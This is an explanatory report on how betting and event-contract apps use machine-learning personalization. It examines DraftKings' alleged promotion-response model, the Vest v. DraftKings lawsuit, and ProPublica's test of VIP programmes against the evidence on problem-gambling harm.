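# Machine learning personalization in betting and event-contract apps, and the evidence on harm

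## How betting apps and event-contract apps make money, and who loses it

A betting app is a phone app through which a bookmaker takes bets on sport and, in some places, casino games. Event-contract apps sell a very similar product, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a team winning on Sunday, and nothing if it does not. In the United States, the states license bookmakers, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts under federal derivatives law. Both kinds of app record every bet, deposit and tap under a named account. Betting companies personalize their apps by feeding those records to machine learning models, which find statistical patterns in them, and using the results to decide which offers, messages, suggested bets and stake limits each customer sees.

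Consumers worldwide will lose nearly US$700 billion a year to commercial gambling by 2028, according to a projection in Monash University's *Urgent global action needed on gambling harms, international experts say*. A small minority of customers lose a large part of the money, and gambling is damaging some of these customers' lives. A company that uses data to find its most valuable customers may therefore target people harmed by gambling, whether or not it means to.

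### How a sportsbook earns its hold

When the two sides of a bet on a basketball game are equally likely to win, an American sportsbook will typically offer both at the same price, a $110 stake to win $100. If one customer backs each side, the sportsbook collects $220, pays the winner $210 (the $110 stake plus $100) and keeps $10. The operator's hold is the share of all money staked that it keeps, here 10/220, or about 4.5%. A bettor at this price has to win 52.4% of the time to break even.

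Customers rarely bet equal amounts on both sides. If they stake $1,100 on the home team and $110 on the visitors, the sportsbook loses $890 if the home team wins and makes $1,000 if the visitors win. The average of those two results is a profit of $55 on $1,210 staked, which is again 4.5%. The hold is therefore an average over many games, and a sportsbook can lose money over a weekend even if its prices are sound.

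Promotions come out of this margin. With a $100 bonus bet, the customer keeps any winnings but not the stake. Placed on the same even-chance bet, it pays about $91 half the time, so it costs the book about $45 on average. To earn that back at a 4.5% hold, the book needs the customer to stake roughly $1,000 of their own money that they would not have bet otherwise. If a regular customer would have bet the $1,000 anyway, the book has given away about $45. Sportsbooks therefore have a strong reason to predict which customers will bet more because of a promotion. With an odds boost, the book instead pays more on a winning bet. Raising the winnings on a $100 even-chance bet from $91 to $110 turns the book's expected gain of about $4.50 into an expected loss of $5.

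### What an exchange does differently

Suppose an event contract pays one dollar if a team wins, and it trades at 60 cents. The buyer puts up 60 cents, another trader who thinks the team will lose puts up the other 40, and a clearing house holds the dollar until the game ends. If the team wins, the buyer collects the dollar and gains 40 cents. If it loses, the other trader collects the dollar and the buyer loses 60 cents. Before fees, the buyer profits on average only if the team's real chance of winning is above 60%, which is why people read the price as a probability. The buyer can also sell before the game ends. If the team takes a lead and the price rises to 80 cents, selling locks in a gain of 20 cents.

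The exchange that runs this market earns a fee on each trade, regardless of who wins. If the fee were one cent a side, the exchange would take two cents for every dollar in the pot. The rest of the losing trader's money goes to other traders, some of them professional firms. A bookmaker, by contrast, sets the price and takes the other side of every bet, so it earns money when customers lose and loses money to customers who win steadily.

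An exchange has no direct financial interest in a particular customer losing, but it still has a conflict of interest because, like a bookmaker, it earns more when customers bet more often.

### The personalization loop

Personalization runs as a loop of four steps: collect data, predict, choose an action, measure the result.

Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* that casinos used to learn about a customer's play only when the customer put a loyalty card into a machine, whereas an online platform records everything by default. They describe 65 categories of measure that researchers have drawn from these records, in five groups: play (bet sizes, net losses); payments in and out; engagement (when and how often someone gambles, and on how many things); use of protective tools such as deposit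 limits; and profile details such as age and registration date.

A model uses these to predict, for example, the chance that a customer will stop betting within a month. The company then picks an action, which might be a bonus bet, a notification about tonight's game, a suggested wager, a lower stake limit or nothing at all. It can measure the effect most reliably by withholding the offer from a random group of similar customers and comparing the two groups' betting afterwards. The results are added to the data, and the process repeats.

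Over many rounds, the system increasingly chooses actions that raise the measured quantity, so the choice of quantity matters a great deal. Account data omit much of the information needed to measure harm. Ghaharian and colleagues note that operators generally cannot see a customer's income, debts or state of mind, and that two identical records can carry very different risks. A $2,000 loss may be an expensive hobby for one customer and the rent for another, but a company that scores its offers by deposits counts both customers as successes.

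In *Enabling safer online gambling*, a short Bournemouth University policy brief, the psychologist John McAlaney urges operators to promote safer gambling with the techniques they already use for marketing. He also urges the British government to make operators explain how algorithms target players for promotions. The research behind the brief found that regular online gamblers were open to personalized safety messages based on their own data, but this doesn't show whether such messages change anyone's betting.

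### Counting people with gambling problems

Problem gambling means gambling that harms the gambler or others. Surveys usually measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about the past twelve months, including whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back to try to win back losses, borrowed money to gamble, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 0 means no problem, 1–2 low risk, 3–7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. The PGSI is a screening tool for populations, and clinicians use different criteria to diagnose gambling disorder.

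The most thorough recent count comes from Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024), who pooled representative surveys from around the world in *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*. They estimate that 1.41% of adults, or about 72 million people, had gambled problematically in the past year (95% confidence interval 1.06% to 1.84%). Including people who gamble with some sign of risk brings the total to 8.7% of adults. Monash University's count of problem gamblers, from a review for an international commission on gambling, is slightly higher at 80 million, but well within Tran and colleagues' margin of error.

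The rate of problematic gambling varies widely by product. Tran and colleagues put it at 15.8% (interval 10.7% to 21.6%) among adults who had played online casino games or slots in the past year, 8.9% among sports bettors, and 2.0% among people who bought lottery or raffle tickets. These figures don't measure the risk that each product creates, because people with gambling problems tend to use many products and are counted among the users of each. Still, a company running a sportsbook or an online casino should expect the share of its customers with gambling problems to be far higher than the 1.4% figure.

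All such estimates depend on the questionnaire. In a 2023 survey for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024), the same people answered two sets of questions; one classified 1.4% of the state's adults as problem gamblers and the other 1.8%. The researchers also adjusted other states' results for differences in method. New Jersey's 2015 telephone survey had found that 0.6% scored 8 or more on the PGSI. The researchers raised that figure to 2.8% to account for the strict cut-off and people's reluctance to admit problems over the phone.

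### How concentrated the losses are

The same Connecticut survey is the source of the figure that the 1.8% of adults with gambling problems account for 51% of sports-betting revenue, though the survey's exact claim is narrower.

Gemini Research, a gambling research consultancy, held the contract for the study, and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran the survey. NORC mailed invitations to a random sample of Connecticut addresses and received 5,259 completed online questionnaires, a response rate of just under 12%. Respondents who had bet on sports estimated their spending on it in a typical month by choosing from ranges or, above $1,000, entering an amount. The 51.0%, labeled a share of revenue in the study, is the problem gamblers' share of this self-reported spending and does not come from operators' account records. The question counted horse racing, e-sports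 and fantasy sports as sports betting, and covered casinos and betting shops as well as apps. On the same basis, problem gamblers accounted for 36.6% of spending at physical casinos, 21.4% at online casinos, 12.4% on lottery products and 21.5% on legal gambling as a whole.

The exact number is uncertain because the mailed survey included only 86 people in the problem category, and not all of them bet on sports. Their yearly spending on all gambling averaged $33,184, but the median was $9,534, so a few very large answers pulled the average up. Those answers also strongly affect any share of the total.

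A rough check against the state's gambling revenue raises a more serious concern. Multiplying each group's average spending by the number of Connecticut adults in it gives about $8.1 billion a year, and reproduces the study's 21.5% almost exactly. But licensed gambling in Connecticut took in only $1.88 billion in 2022. Residents also gambled out of state, with friends or illegally, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap, especially since the $1.88 billion includes losses by visitors. Many people probably reported the total they had staked rather than their losses, or guessed too high. The shares would be unaffected if everyone overstated by the same proportion, but 51% is too high if heavy gamblers overstated more, and nobody can tell from the survey alone whether they did.

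The concentration of spending is much better established than the figure. In the Connecticut data, 5.1% of gamblers accounted for 75% of all reported spending, and the researchers cite earlier work that found the same kind of skew across games and countries. At-risk gamblers, who fall below the threshold for problem gambling, made up 4.9% of adults but supplied 49.1% of all reported spending, more than twice the problem gamblers' share. In Massachusetts, researchers at UMass Amherst attributed 90% of casino revenue to problem and at-risk gamblers together, according to Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024), whose headline omits the at-risk group. The Massachusetts figure covers casinos, not apps.

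In the talk *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey*, Volberg (2024), the Connecticut study's principal investigator, said that too large a share of revenue comes from people experiencing gambling harms and suggested automated alerts when someone's gambling escalates. Volberg, who also co-authored the review by Tran and colleagues, declared research funding from governments and no affiliation with the gambling industry in the previous ten years.

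### What studies count as harm

Studies mostly measure debt and other money trouble, psychological distress, damage to relationships, and suicidal thoughts or attempts. The survey for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services covered all of these and limited each question to harm caused by gambling. Among the problem gamblers surveyed, 67.2% reported significant guilt, anxiety or depression, in themselves or someone close to them. Serious financial worries, heavy borrowing or selling possessions were reported by 51.6%, and 13.5% had filed for bankruptcy. In their relationships, 30.0% reported serious trouble with a partner, family or friends, 14.0% reported domestic violence, and 7.3% reported separation or divorce.

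Of the 86 problem gamblers, 11.3% said they had thought about suicide because of gambling, and 1.4%, or about one person, said they had attempted it. Adding respondents from an online panel, for a total of 415 problem gamblers, raised the figures to 16.9% and 8.4%. The larger sample is unweighted, and the panel's invitation mentioned gambling, which tends to attract heavy gamblers, so the true rates are uncertain.

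These answers have two limitations. Several of the harm questions are also used to place people in the problem category, so that category's high rates of distress and money trouble are partly a matter of definition. Respondents also have to judge for themselves what gambling caused, which is difficult because many people with gambling problems also have drug, alcohol or mental health problems, and a divorce can have several causes.

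Official records do not settle the question either. Bankruptcy filings in Connecticut fell from 7,154 in 2013 to 2,536 in 2022, even though the state introduced legal online betting in 2021. Harm that affects one or two adults in a hundred can be severe for them and still not be visible in a statewide total that changes for other reasons.

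## DraftKings' model of which customers respond to promotions

DraftKings, a Boston company, runs a large American sportsbook and an online casino. On September 19, 2026, the New York Times published *At DraftKings, AI Targets the Gamblers Likeliest to Lose*, an investigation into how the company chooses who gets its promotions. According to *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026), which describes a lawsuit and takes most of its facts from the article, the reporters interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos, presentations, Slack messages and betting records from experiments on customers. They described a promotion-response model, which predicts how much a promotion would change a customer's betting or losses.

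### What former employees described

DraftKings began building the model in mid-2023. Data scientists trained it on historical records, and Jayden Butts, then a data analyst at the company, was assigned to test it on real customers, according to passages of the Times article quoted in Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026). Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". Economists use the word for how strongly demand responds to price, and a promotion works like a price cut on gambling. Demand is elastic if a 10% price cut raises sales by 20%, and inelastic if it raises them by only 2%.

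DraftKings labeled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. It labeled the rest "elastic". The labels are relative because the cut-off was the average score, so a customer could be labeled "elastic" even if an offer to them wouldn't pay for itself.

According to Levine's summary of the lawsuit, the model used dozens of data points per customer, including how often they played, their daily balances and how much they typically lost relative to what they wagered. It also used a second model's estimate of how likely each customer was to stop gambling. A higher score from the first model meant that DraftKings expected the customer to lose more for each promotion offered. The plaintiff alleges that the company then sent elastic customers additional emails, texts, app notifications and offers.

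Butts mainly wanted to know whether each customer would bring in more than DraftKings gave them. If so, Butts told the Times, the company would "open the floodgates". Two other former employees said they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and had been told not to put any protections in place.

Another team at DraftKings worked on a model that used account data to flag customers who may be gambling harmfully. Jake Shannin, who was on the team, said even simple rules gave a "better-than-guessing sense" of which customers would need an intervention. The team planned to present its model in early 2025 to company officials including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the company canceled the meeting on the day it was scheduled. Two former employees said DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts to build a similar model.

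Landes's *DraftKings Allegedly Used AI to Target Bonus Bets* describes the problem-gambling tool as never finished. "Shelved" fits Shannin's account better, since the team had a model ready to show. Kalani confirmed to the Times that the leadership had collectively decided against trying to predict which customers would develop gambling problems. The two sides disagree about the reason for that decision.

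### Casino players or sports bettors?

Reports differ on which customers the promotion model covered. MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026) describes the targets as customers with a history of losing bets. Nishar's *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, states that an online sports betting company has trained a model to find "losing gamblers". Most readers of either article would picture someone betting on football.

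The model that Butts tested was for the online casino. The Times calls it "the new casino model", and the lawsuit, which draws on the same reporting, also describes a model for the online casino. The plaintiff alleges that DraftKings started building similar models for sports betting around the same time, but the evidence about scores, labels and weekly updates concerns casino players.

A few sports bettors are skilled enough to win over time, so a bookmaker can separate them from the customers "likeliest to lose." In slots, every player is expected to lose, and the expected loss is the amount staked multiplied by the hold. At a 5% hold, an extra $1,600 of spins costs any player about $80 on average. A casino's model can therefore only sort slots players by how much they are likely to stake, on which games, and how much an offer would change that.

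Gambling problems are also more common among casino players. Tran and colleagues estimate that the worldwide rate for online casino games and slots is nearly twice the rate for sports betting. Defector, citing the Times investigation, notes that online casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

### How uplift modelling works

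Uplift modelling is a statistical method for predicting how much an offer would change each customer's behavior. A company can't observe the same customer both with and without the offer in the same month, so it runs an experiment instead.

Suppose a casino picks 20,000 customers and sends a random half of them a promotion that costs the casino $20 per customer. Because the split is random, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, including things the casino can't see, such as income. Over the next month, the customers with the offer lose an average of $95 of their own money and the customers without it lose $80. The promotion raised losses by $15 per customer but cost $20, so sending it to everyone would lose the casino $5 per customer.

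But the average hides large differences between customers, and the model's task is to find them. In one common version, analysts train two models. The first learns from the customers who got the offer, and predicts a customer's loss from their account data. The second learns to do the same from the customers who did not. The analysts then run both models on every customer, which gives each person two predicted losses, and calculate:

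net gain = (predicted loss with the offer − predicted loss without it) − cost of the offer

They rank customers by the result and send the promotion to everyone above zero, or as far down the list as the budget reaches.

The casino can check the ranking on another 20,000 customers by taking the highest-scoring tenth and again withholding the offer from a random half. If the 1,000 customers with the offer lose $80 more on average than the 1,000 without it, the model appears to work. But if individual monthly losses have a standard deviation of $600, the standard error of that difference is 600 × √(2/1,000), or about $27, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $27 to $133. Even a good test therefore leaves the size of the effect on the group uncertain, and it can't confirm the prediction for any one customer.

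### Three models that pick three different customers

Consider three customers and the same $20 promotion. All the losses are for the coming month.

| Customer | Expected loss without the offer | Expected loss with it | Extra loss | Extra loss minus $20 cost | Chance of quitting without the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $210 | $10 | −$10 | 5% |
| B | $50 | $130 | $80 | $60 | 10% |
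| C | $5 | $15 | $10 | −$10 | 90% |

A lifetime-value model predicts how much profit a customer will bring over the whole relationship. If these months are typical, it would favor customer A, even though A would have lost $200 anyway and the casino spends $20 to gain $10. According to the newsletter Huddle Up, whose author spoke to professional bettors and people who had worked at large sportsbooks, sportsbooks start estimating an account's value as soon as the customer opens it. They use details such as address, device, payment method and how often the customer checks the app.

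An uplift model picks B, who loses a quarter as much as A without the offer but responds far more strongly to it.

A churn model, which predicts how likely each customer is to stop gambling with the company, picks customer C. On its own, it is a poor way to choose who gets a promotion because it does not predict whether the promotion would change C's mind.

Combining churn with uplift can change the ranking considerably, and according to the lawsuit, DraftKings' score combines the two. Suppose C loses $50 a month when active, and the offer lowers the chance of quitting from 90% to 70%. That reduction is worth only $10 in the first month, but if customers who stay remain for a year, it is worth 0.2 × $50 × 12, or $120, for a net gain of $100. If the offer affects B for only a month, B's net gain is $60, so C, who was about to quit, moves to the top of the list.

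C may be bored, may have found a better app, or may be trying to stop gambling, and the account records could look the same in each case. Defector also describes a CBS News report in which a former employee of FanDuel, a rival sportsbook, said the company used customer data to target people who were taking a break from gambling.

An uplift model has some advantages for customers as well as for the company. Sportsbooks generally subtract promotions from the revenue they report to investors. If the casino stops sending A the offer, it gives up $10 that A would have lost but saves $20 on the promotion, so its reported revenue rises by $10. A, who loses the most of the three customers, also gets fewer inducements to gamble. A company that moved from lifetime value to uplift might therefore send fewer promotions to some of its heaviest gamblers.

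It is not certain that DraftKings' model was an uplift model in the strict sense. The word "elasticity", the experiments on customers and a score based on losses per promotion all suggest that it was, but Butts's question is more ambiguous. A company could answer it by comparing a customer's total losses with the cost of the promotions, without subtracting what the customer would have lost anyway. A would then be an excellent target, with $210 in losses against $20 in promotions, and the heaviest losers would get the most offers. Whether the company subtracted the losses that would have happened anyway matters more for people with gambling problems than whether it used machine learning.

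### Does the ranking select people with gambling problems?

Many critics infer from the Times investigation that DraftKings aimed promotions at people with gambling problems. This inference holds only if the company ranked customers by how much more they would lose if offered a promotion and acted on that ranking, people with gambling problems tended to rank high, and the company did not remove them from the list before sending the offers.

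There is good evidence that DraftKings built and tested such a ranking. A named former analyst described the work, the reporters saw internal documents, and Kalani defended the tools as ordinary marketing. It is less clear how many customers received offers because of the score, or for how long, since testing the model on real customers doesn't mean DraftKings used it to allocate its whole promotion budget.

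It is much harder to establish whether people with gambling problems rank high, but there are two reasons to expect it. First, if an offer raises everyone's losses by 10%, a customer who loses $2,000 a month loses another $200, while one who loses $50 loses another $5. Ranking by extra dollars therefore favors heavy losers unless their percentage response is far weaker. Dividing by the size of the promotion would reduce this effect if heavy losers also get bigger offers. Second, people who return to win back their losses, or who struggle to stop once they have started, may turn a small bonus into a long session.

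There are also reasons to doubt it. Someone who already gambles every dollar they can find can't bet more, so they would look inelastic. The most responsive customers might instead be casual players who log in only when there is a bonus. Customer B could be either a bargain hunter or someone in the early stages of a serious problem. The Connecticut survey can't settle this because it measured spending, not responses to offers.

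The former employees' accounts give no indication that DraftKings removed vulnerable customers from the list, at least for the projects they worked on. Self-exclusion would have kept out people who had already barred themselves. DraftKings had other responsible-gambling procedures, but it had decided against the kind of model that could have flagged vulnerable customers automatically.

Offers sent to a casino's top-scoring customers would reach many people with gambling problems, even if those people were no more likely than others to score highly. Suppose 16% of a casino's customers have gambling problems, close to the worldwide estimate for online casino and slots players, and the casino sends extra offers to the top-scoring tenth. If people with gambling problems are as likely as others to be in that tenth, they make up 16% of it. If they are twice as likely, they make up 28%, and if half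 as likely, 9%. The worldwide estimate has a wide margin of error and may not match DraftKings' customers.

The company could find out the real figure fairly cheaply by sending the PGSI questionnaire to random samples of elastic and inelastic customers and letting independent researchers link the answers to the scores. With 1,000 replies from each group, if 20% of one group and 14% of the other were in the problem range, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. Low response rates would weaken the results, particularly if people with gambling problems were less willing to answer a survey from a casino.

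Self-exclusion records are a quicker check because the company already has them. If elastic customers later excluded themselves much more often than inelastic ones, that would be a warning sign, although many people with gambling problems never self-exclude.

To learn whether the promotions increase losses most among people with gambling problems, researchers would need to combine the survey with a randomized experiment and ask the questions before anyone gets an offer. Grouping customers by later behavior, such as self-exclusion, would mislead, because a promotion might lead someone to self-exclude or to put it off.

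DraftKings could also have run Shannin's risk model and the promotion model on the same customers and counted how many both flagged. The count would have been rough, because the risk model makes mistakes, but it would have required no new data.

### DraftKings' defense

DraftKings told three Democratic lawmakers that it does not target customers who are likely to lose, but withheld figures on losses and revenue. The lawmakers had asked about its VIP programme and its use of AI (Tupikova, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*, November 9, 2026).

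The denial could be accurate in the sense that a company that ranks customers by their response to promotions is not choosing them for their past losses or total expected losses. In the example above, an uplift model drops A, the biggest loser, in favor of B. Headlines about "losing bettors" blur this distinction, and the company can fairly object to them. But if the denial means that expected losses played no part in the score, it is harder to reconcile with the accounts of the former employees, who described a model that measured a customer's response in expected losses.

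Kalani's main defense is that other companies use the same marketing tools to bring people to their products. This is true of the gambling industry, where the practice is older than DraftKings' model. Axios' *Casinos are using AI for even greater advantage* (2019) reported that a startup called IKASI was helping casinos predict who would spend or lose big and target them with incentives to keep playing. In the same article, Silvia Kairouz, who directs an addiction research lab at Concordia University in Montreal, called the trend a big public health concern.

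The comparison with other industries is weaker. A supermarket that predicts which shoppers will respond to a coupon also wants them to spend more, but they get groceries for their money. A casino's revenue is its customers' losses, so the customers who will spend more because of an offer will also lose more because of it. Kalani replies that customers are buying entertainment, and that those who bet within their means are betting for fun. That is surely true of many customers, but the argument depends on whether they are betting within their means, which DraftKings can't check for most customers from betting records alone.

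DraftKings also offers tools that let customers protect themselves, including limits on deposits, wagers and time, cool-off periods and self-exclusion, according to a presentation it filed with the Alaska legislature (DraftKings, 2025). In January 2025 it added a page where customers can see their time spent, deposits, withdrawals and net wins or losses. Customers have to choose to use these tools, whereas the promotion model updated its scores every week whether or not the customer did anything. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how a ProPublica reporter received a VIP invitation after about a week of betting this way.

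Kalani told the Times that DraftKings decided against predicting gambling problems because "We evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based." The company considered its existing system a "better methodology". The objection is serious because "better than guessing" is a low standard, and a model that wrongly labels thousands of people as problem gamblers could itself do harm if the company closed their accounts.

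But how accurate a model has to be depends on how the company uses it. If DraftKings used a risk score only to hold back bonuses, a wrongly flagged customer would miss only a free bet, so even a fairly inaccurate model could be good enough. DraftKings also had the means to gather the missing evidence, since it was already testing its promotion model on real customers.

### *Vest v. DraftKings*

Eleven days after the Times article, on September 30, 2026, a customer from West Virginia filed a proposed class action, *Vest v. DraftKings, Inc.* (No. 1:26-cv-14462), in the federal district court in Massachusetts. Judge Brian E. Murphy is assigned to the case. The plaintiff has used DraftKings' sportsbook and casino for several years and gambles thousands of dollars a year on them.

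The suit is based on DraftKings' privacy notices. Under the heading "Responsible Play", the company tells customers that it "may use" their information "to assess whether you are responsibly playing", and that it may contact them with resources if it sees signs of trouble. The plaintiff argues that these notices are part of the company's agreement with anyone who opens and funds an account. DraftKings allegedly broke that agreement by using the same data to find people likely to keep losing and give them more reasons to bet, and by never telling them.

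The plaintiff reports receiving at least about 70 emails, texts, notifications and other messages in roughly 30 days, and says some offers arrived after a few days without a bet. A model that takes churn into account could produce that pattern, but so could a simple rule that sends a bonus to anyone inactive for three days. The messages alone therefore don't show whether a model chose this customer.

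The plaintiff wants DraftKings to return money that customers paid after it targeted them, to pay damages and to stop the practice. The proposed nationwide class covers customers whom the model flagged or who received promotions based on it.

DraftKings could respond that the notice says the company "may" check for responsible play, which a court might read as permission rather than a promise. It could also point out that it has disclosed some targeting. Its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, states that it may show personalized ads based on information from customers' use of its services. The plaintiff could reply that a general statement about personalized ads doesn't disclose that the company ranks customers by how much more they would lose.

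The accusation that DraftKings singles out vulnerable people also goes beyond the evidence about the model. According to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*, the plaintiff accuses the company of identifying "vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose". The former employees described a score for customers' losses in response to promotions. Nobody has published data on how many high scorers were vulnerable, though a claim based on a broken promise may not need it.

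The parties could also dispute whether gambling losses count as a legal injury, since the customers chose to bet. DraftKings argued that they do not in a separate suit over one of its sign-up bonuses. According to the trade site InGame, the judge rejected this argument for the time being and held that losses can qualify under Massachusetts law if bettors show they placed the bets specifically to pursue a bonus that they say was misleading.

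The plaintiff in *Vest* would similarly have to separate the losses that the targeting caused from those that would have happened anyway. DraftKings' own experiments may be the best evidence for this. If the company withheld promotions from some customers at random, its records would show how much more the customers with offers lost on average, but not how much any particular customer lost because of an offer. A court could use the average to estimate damages for the whole class.

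When Levine described the case on October 5, 2026, the court had not ruled on any of the allegations or certified a class, and DraftKings had not yet had a chance to answer. Massachusetts regulators are investigating separately and Maine's are monitoring the matter, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing. If the plaintiff wins only on the privacy notices, DraftKings might be able to keep using such a model by rewriting the notices.

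## VIP programmes and a reporter's test of the safeguards

A promotion-response model can pick a customer for an offer without anyone at the company knowing who the customer is. Sportsbooks also assign VIP hosts to the customers who stake or lose the most. These employees text and email the customers individually and give them bonuses, gifts and tickets to games.

### How a customer becomes a VIP

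Sportsbooks keep their selection rules largely private, so most of what outsiders know comes from customers, former employees and a letter that FanDuel sent to Congress. Huddle Up reported that sportsbooks start valuing an account as soon as it opens. VIP invitations can follow quickly. Pearson, Simani and Park (2026) report in *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* that Joe Early, a restaurant manager, had not been with DraftKings long when a representative contacted him three times to suggest trying the VIP programme. That timing is consistent with a company acting on early estimates of a customer's value, but it doesn't show what DraftKings scored.

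In its letter, FanDuel (2026) describes two stages in reviewing customers for its VIP programme. Staff first confirm that the account is active and in good standing, then check its history for fraud, disputed card payments, abuse of promotions, notes from the responsible-gaming team and the reason for any earlier departure from the programme. The company considers the customer's "on-platform behavior" only after these checks. The letter doesn't specify which behavior earns an invitation, and the listed checks don't include income or whether the customer can afford the losses.

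FanDuel awards five points for each dollar of contest entry fees and requires 600,000 points for VIP status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel sent a personal message from Phillies star Bryce Harper* (2026). A customer would need to spend $120,000 in fees to earn that many points. The threshold may be different for sports bettors, because "contest entry fee" is a term from fantasy sports. The points expire after a year of inactivity, which gives customers who are thinking of stopping a small reason to continue.

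DraftKings runs a three-week tryout called the VIP Showcase, which offers special promotions, and ranks its VIPs in tiers. Early reached the second-highest tier, "diamond", after betting more than $1 million over two years and losing more than $100,000.

*Sports betting sites make it all too easy* describes an elementary school teacher, Matt, whose DraftKings host texted almost every day with bonuses and free tickets. Matt had the gifts shipped to the school so that no one at home would notice them. According to Matt, DraftKings never asked about employment, ability to afford the betting or a possible gambling problem.

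Sportsbooks often limit how much winning customers can bet, so some professional gamblers imitate addicts to stay in the sportsbooks' favor, according to How Gambling Works' *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts*. If the tactic works, sportsbooks are giving better treatment to people who look addicted, or at least aren't penalizing them for it.

### Ten weeks of betting like a problem gambler

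In spring 2026 Jake Pearson, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, set out to learn whether a sportsbook would stop a customer who showed the classic signs of addiction. *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026) describes his ten-week test on DraftKings and FanDuel, paid for by ProPublica and filmed throughout. The $22,000 in the title covers both apps, and Pearson lost about $10,000 of it on DraftKings.

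ProPublica's *Our Reporter Spent 10 Weeks Gambling on DraftKings* (2026) explains that the plan drew on a panel of addiction specialists, recovering gambling addicts and professional bettors. Pearson bet early, late and often, raised the stakes and chased losses, placing bigger bets after losing to win the money back. Pearson and Alcantara report that the bets grew from $40 to as much as $1,500 on a game. In one two-hour spree, Pearson placed 64 bets on the French Open, some of them microbets on a single point. In one weekend, Pearson played 500 rounds of online blackjack, which made up about half of all the bets in the test.

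About a week in, Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by chasing losses. An invitation to the VIP Showcase arrived the next day. One of the advisers, the professional bettor Isaac Rose-Berman, had thought beforehand that loss chasing might prompt an invitation, according to *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the news site Novaknown. DraftKings then made Pearson a full VIP with a personal host. Reaching that status took three weeks and about $6,000 in losses, according to the reporter's own account, *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* (Pearson, 2026).

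The first responsible-gaming prompt also came after about a week and thousands of dollars in losses. DraftKings showed it because the law required it, not because of Pearson's betting pattern, and Pearson clicked "I Understand" and carried on. New Jersey has a rule of this kind, which requires sportsbooks to interrupt customers once their deposits reach $2,500. Defector's *How Much Protection Do Online Sportsbooks Owe Their Patrons* describes a DraftKings customer there, with the username MDallo1990, who reached the threshold after about a month. State law required no further freeze. According to a lawsuit over the account, monthly deposits averaged about $2,000 for the rest of 2020 and more than $12,000 in 2021.

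DraftKings told Pearson that it had sent 32 responsible-gaming notices during the test, a count that includes emails it sent to every customer. Pearson saw betting-related notices inside the app on 14 of 71 gambling days. Promotions sometimes came soon after responsible-gaming messages. On May 7, DraftKings showed Pearson a responsible-gaming video, and hours later it sent a notification with the words "Bet, settle, repeat!" to promote bets on individual baseball plate appearances.

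One safeguard worked as intended. When Pearson chose a three-day cool-off, the app refused all logins, and promotions eased off right afterward. Less than a week later, though, Pearson offered to deposit $5,000 and the host added $1,250 in betting credits. Pearson started that exchange, so the host did not lure back someone who had stayed away, but the host still paid a 25% bonus on a large deposit to a customer who had just taken a break. Rose-Berman's newsletter describes deposit offers after cool-offs as common but calls the evidence anecdotal. Ohio regulators have since proposed limits on when sportsbooks may send ads to customers who use such tools (Pearson, 2026, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*). Louisiana opened an inquiry into how sportsbooks entice customers.

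Speaking for DraftKings, Kalani said that Pearson's activity had not triggered a manual review and that the system had worked as intended. Kalani also warned against drawing conclusions about other customers from one account. When asked whether DraftKings closes accounts based on betting history alone, Kalani answered, "Yes, we do that all the time." The company declined to give a number.

In late October, a month after the investigation was published, DraftKings closed Pearson's account "at DraftKings' discretion". The company gave no reason, and Pearson had not placed a bet in months, so the closure is not evidence that the safeguards eventually worked.

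### What one account can show

Pearson's test is good evidence that DraftKings can invite a customer who is visibly chasing losses into its VIP programme. The reporter planned the behavior in advance and recorded the results as they came in, which makes the account more reliable than a gambler's recollection. A single test can't show how often this happens. Even if DraftKings' safeguards stopped 90% of customers who bet this way, one tester would have a 10% chance of getting through.

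The test also does not show why DraftKings chose Pearson. The company may have reacted to the loss chasing, or it may invite anyone who stakes enough in a week, including calm bettors with the same turnover. To tell which, testers would need two sets of accounts that lose the same amount, one by chasing losses and the other by betting steadily. At $6,000 an account, 20 accounts in each set would cost about $240,000. DraftKings could find out far more cheaply by counting how many of its VIPs had shown warning signs before it invited them.

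We can infer more about other customers from Kalani's reply than from the invitation, because if the system worked as intended, another customer with the same record would also go without a manual review. DraftKings could defend a high threshold, since some people can afford to lose $10,000 in ten weeks and staff can't examine everyone who has a reckless month. But it could review only the customers it was about to assign a host, as FanDuel says it does.

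ProPublica concluded that the app's design and promotions overpowered its safety features. The test alone can't support that conclusion. Pearson had set out to behave like a problem gambler and clicked through the prompts as part of the role, so even a message that would have made a real customer stop for the night had no chance of working. Pearson was also betting an employer's money and didn't feel a real addict's urge to gamble.

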